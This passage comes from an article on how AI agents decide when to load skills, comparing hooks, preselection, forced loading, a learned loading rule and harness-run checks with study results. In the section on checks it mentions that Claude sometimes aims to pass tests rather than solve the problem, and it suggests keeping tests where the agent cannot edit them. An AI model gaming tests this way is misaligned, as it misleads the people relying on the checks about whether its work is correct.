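The hook also uses tokens whenever it adds a skill the agent didn't need, and it can slow the agent down. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's setup check, /doctor, looks for slow hooks. The biggest drawback is probably that someone has to write and maintain a rule for each skill. A hook is therefore best suited to a few important skills that a recognisable event can trigger, and it does nothing in situations its author didn't foresee.

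### Choosing a few skills before the agent starts

Preselection gives the job of choosing to a separate step. A selector reads the task, picks up to five skills, and shows the agent only their names and descriptions. The agent still has to load them. Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of selector with GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 on 82 SkillsBench tasks:

- A language model reads the full list and chooses from it.
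- A similarity search converts the task and each description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the five closest skills.
- A hybrid selector has a language model write several search queries for different parts of the task, collects up to 100 candidates, and has the model choose among them.

| Distractors | Who narrows the list | Loaded-skill recall | Zero-load rate | Tasks passed | Tokens per run |
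|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nobody | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% | 632,000 |
| 100 | Language model | 73.0% | 9.5% | 54.9% | 508,000 |
| 1,000 | Nobody | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 |
| 1,000 | Language model | 62.0% | 9.8% | 51.6% | 547,000 |
| 1,000 | Similarity search | 58.6% | 13.2% | 46.5% | 503,000 |
| 1,000 | Hybrid | 67.1% | 9.1% | 52.8% | 554,000 |
| 10,000 | Similarity search | 48.5% | 18.0% | 41.5% | 469,000 |
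| 10,000 | Hybrid | 55.2% | 10.7% | 50.4% | 547,000 |

With 1,000 distractors, the language-model selector raised the pass rate by 13 points to 51.6%, the same as with no distractors, and cut token use by nearly three-quarters. That improvement is about 32 of the 246 task-model combinations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement with 100 distractors is about 13 combinations, so it could be due to chance. With ten distractors, preselection had no clear benefit. The pass rate was 52.4% with the language-model selector and 54.3% without it.

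On the ten tasks used for the masking experiments, preselection by a language model raised recall from 18.6% to 50.4%, and the hybrid raised it to 61.1%. With an extra instruction to plan skill use first, recall was 44.6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that narrowing the list is more reliable than strengthening the prompt. However, the language-model selector's advantage over the extra instruction is small for so few tasks, and the instruction needs no additional model call.

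The language-model selector took a median of 8 seconds with ten distractors and 19 seconds with 1,000. The hybrid took 33 and 41 seconds because it calls a model twice. A user would hardly notice these delays in a SkillsBench run, which takes over 15 minutes, but 19 seconds is a long wait in a conversation where answers normally arrive within seconds. With 1,000 distractors, one in ten of the language-model selector's selections took at least 73 seconds.

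A selector can also remove skills that the agent needs. The tasks have 2.52 relevant skills on average. The language-model selector kept 2.11 of them with 100 distractors and 1.78 with 1,000, so with 1,000 distractors nearly 30% were missing from the agent's list. Agents also failed to load some of the relevant skills that remained. With 1,000 distractors, the selector found 73.9% of the relevant skills and the agents loaded 62.0%, so they missed roughly one in six of those the selector found.

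### Needs that arise later

A selector that runs once can only use what is in the request. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the documents in a folder, and one turns out to be a scanned page that needs text recognition. The request doesn't mention scans, so nothing in it leads the selector to include the text-recognition skill. When the agent opens the file, the skill isn't on its list. An agent with the full list could have noticed the skill at that point.

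The web-shopping experiment described earlier suggests that choosing skills again at every step can help. Liu and colleagues also propose revisiting the selection during a run, but haven't tested it. With a library of 1,000 skills, each selection uses about 36,000 tokens and takes 19 seconds. Forty selections would take nearly 13 minutes and add about 1.4 million tokens, bringing the total back to roughly what a run uses with no preselection. A harness could instead select again only when something changes, such as when the agent opens a new type of file or a command fails. That would catch the scanned page, but not an error that produces no visible change.

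Deleting skills also shortens the list. Claude Code's /doctor command reports unused skills and the context they take up, so the user can remove them. But the activation gap makes this risky, because a skill that agents wrongly ignore will also appear unused. Before deleting a skill, a user should check whether the agent failed at tasks the skill covers.

### Loading the best match every time

Because agents sometimes ignore even preselected skills, a developer might put the full text of the best match into the context every time, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether to load it. Forced selection worked fairly well for the six open-weight models that Su and colleagues tested.

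Guo and colleagues found much less benefit in the 199-task comparison described earlier, which tested GPT-5.6 Terra on questions about mathematics, logic, theorems and medical calculations. For the wrong skill, they used the highest-ranked incorrect result of a keyword search.

The wrong skill turned 12 correct answers into errors, six of which recurred when Guo and colleagues repeated the runs. The net loss was only six answers, so the wrong skill must also have corrected six errors. That loss was not statistically significant, and some of the changes in both directions were probably chance.

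Loading the wrong skill was far more often wasteful than harmful. On 169 of the 199 questions, it did not change whether the answer was correct but increased a combined measure of tokens and time. The right skill did the same on 142 questions, mostly because Terra could already answer them. Always loading a skill therefore makes most sense when the model often fails without one and the system rarely picks the wrong one.

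### Learning from earlier runs

To avoid this waste, Guo and colleagues built SkillApt, a rule for deciding whether to load a skill, based on records of earlier tasks. They ran each of those tasks once with the skill and once without. Each pair of runs scores 1 if only the run with the skill succeeded, 0 if only the run without it succeeded, and ½ if both had the same result.

For a new task, the rule takes up to five earlier tasks that used the same skill and share the most wording with the new one. It then calculates

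p = (0.5 + Σ wy) / (1 + Σ w)

where y is the value of each pair and w is how similar its task is to the new one. The rule loads the skill if p is above 0.5. Pairs with the same result have no effect on the decision, because they pull p towards 0.5 and never across it. The rule therefore amounts to loading the skill if the tasks it fixed resemble the new task more, in total, than the tasks it broke. Suppose the skill fixed one earlier task with a similarity of 0.6 and made no difference to two others with similarities of 0.5 and 0.3. Then p = (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.15) / 2.4 = 0.625, and the rule loads the skill.

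On the 160 logic and medical tasks described earlier, this rule did as well as Terra's own choices with far fewer loads. Its gain over never loading a skill came from only five of the 20 skills. On a second set of 240 tasks with 12 other skills, Terra solved 209 with the rule, 202 when it chose for itself, and 197 with no skills. The difference between 209 and 202 could be due to chance, but the rule again led to far fewer loads (74 against 229). On 80 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rule raised the success rate from 65% to 70%, which was not statistically significant.

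The rule needs to learn from runs without the skill as well as runs with it. In the 240 pairs that the rule learned from, Terra succeeded 227 times with a skill, but it also succeeded on 204 of those tasks without one. A version of the rule that learned only from runs with the skill chose to load it on 99.4% of new tasks. Guo and colleagues also had one model turn the paired records into written conditions for using each skill, and a second model apply them. That version solved 137 of the 160 tasks, compared with 146 for the rule, so the written conditions probably left out some useful information.

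Collecting the records takes 24 runs per skill, or about 32,000 tokens based on the study's average token counts. The rule saves about 620 tokens per task compared with letting Terra choose, so a skill would have to come up on about 50 tasks to save as many tokens as collecting its records used. Longer tasks would make each pair use many more tokens. A skill with no records never loads under this rule, so a new skill would go unused until someone had tested it.

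The rule loads the skill if the model has repeatedly made the same kind of mistake and the skill fixed it, regardless of the model's confidence. But this works only if someone noticed the earlier mistakes. Guo and colleagues point out that insufficient tests can accept wrong programs. If a test accepts the wrong result both with and without the skill, the pair counts as ½ and gives the rule no information.

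Researchers can also train the model itself. *Skill or Skip?*, by Guo and colleagues, describes a method that continues the same partly finished run twice, with and without the skill, and trains the model to prefer the better choice. It does this for both single steps and whole runs. A model trained this way could load a skill when the need arises mid-task, whereas SkillApt decides from the initial question. But training requires access to the model's weights, so most users of commercial models can't do it themselves.

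### Checks that run whatever the agent believes

Tests, linters (programs that flag suspicious code) and required reviews check the agent's work rather than influence what it reads. The harness can run them whenever the agent tries to finish, whether or not the agent thinks they are necessary.

A failed check can also lead the agent to load a skill. When an agent is confident in a wrong answer, nothing in its context indicates that it needs a skill. A failed test adds an error message, which the agent can match to a skill if the description covers that kind of error. This requires running the check and making a second attempt.

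The check loses this advantage if the agent decides when to run it. Anthropic moved its instructions for verification and code review out of Claude Code's system prompt and into skills that Claude loads when needed, which saves context on other tasks. But an agent that wrongly judges its work correct may not load the verification skill either. The harness should start the check for work where mistakes would have serious consequences.

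Asking an agent to check itself is a partial substitute. Anthropic reports that telling a model to verify its answer against stated criteria reliably catches errors, especially in coding and mathematics. It advises against this instruction for Opus 5, which already verifies its work well and would use extra time and tokens on more checking. But Qwen3.5-9B approved nearly all of its failed attempts at one task. A self-check is more likely to work if the agent gets new information from it, for example by running the program or opening the source of a claim.

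Passing a check doesn't guarantee good work either. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes focuses on passing the tests rather than writing a general solution. It suggests telling Claude not to write code that works only for the test inputs, and not to remove or edit the tests. A harness can enforce the second rule by keeping its own copy of the tests where the agent can't change them. Checks also take time, so a developer might run quick ones after each edit and save a 20-minute suite for the end.

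### One confident error under each remedy

Suppose a user asks for installation instructions for a software library. The agent is sure that the latest version is 3.1, but the current version is actually 4.0. The agent has a fact-checking skill installed that would have it look up the version number.

| Remedy | What happens | Is the error corrected? |
|---|---|---|
| Description that ends "Use when unsure" | The agent is sure, so it doesn't load the skill | No |
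| Description that begins "Use before stating any version number" | The agent can recognise the situation, but has to think of the skill while writing | Sometimes |
| Order to check skills before starting | The agent looks for skills about installation and may see no need to check facts | Probably not |
| Hook that runs when the agent saves a file containing a version number | The harness adds the skill's text | Yes, if the agent follows it |
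| Preselection from the request | The selector picks a skill for writing documentation and may leave out the one for checking facts | Probably not |
| Rule learned from earlier runs | The skill loads if it corrected errors on similar requests | Only if someone had noticed those errors |
| Loading the best match every time | The documentation skill loads, because it matches the request better | No |
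| Check against the library's official release list | A script finds that 3.1 is not the current version | Yes, if the agent corrects the number it reports |

The choice of check matters even here. A developer might test the instructions by running them on a clean computer, which would catch a misspelled command or a version that doesn't exist. But version 3.1 exists and would install without an error, so the test would pass and the user would get the old version.
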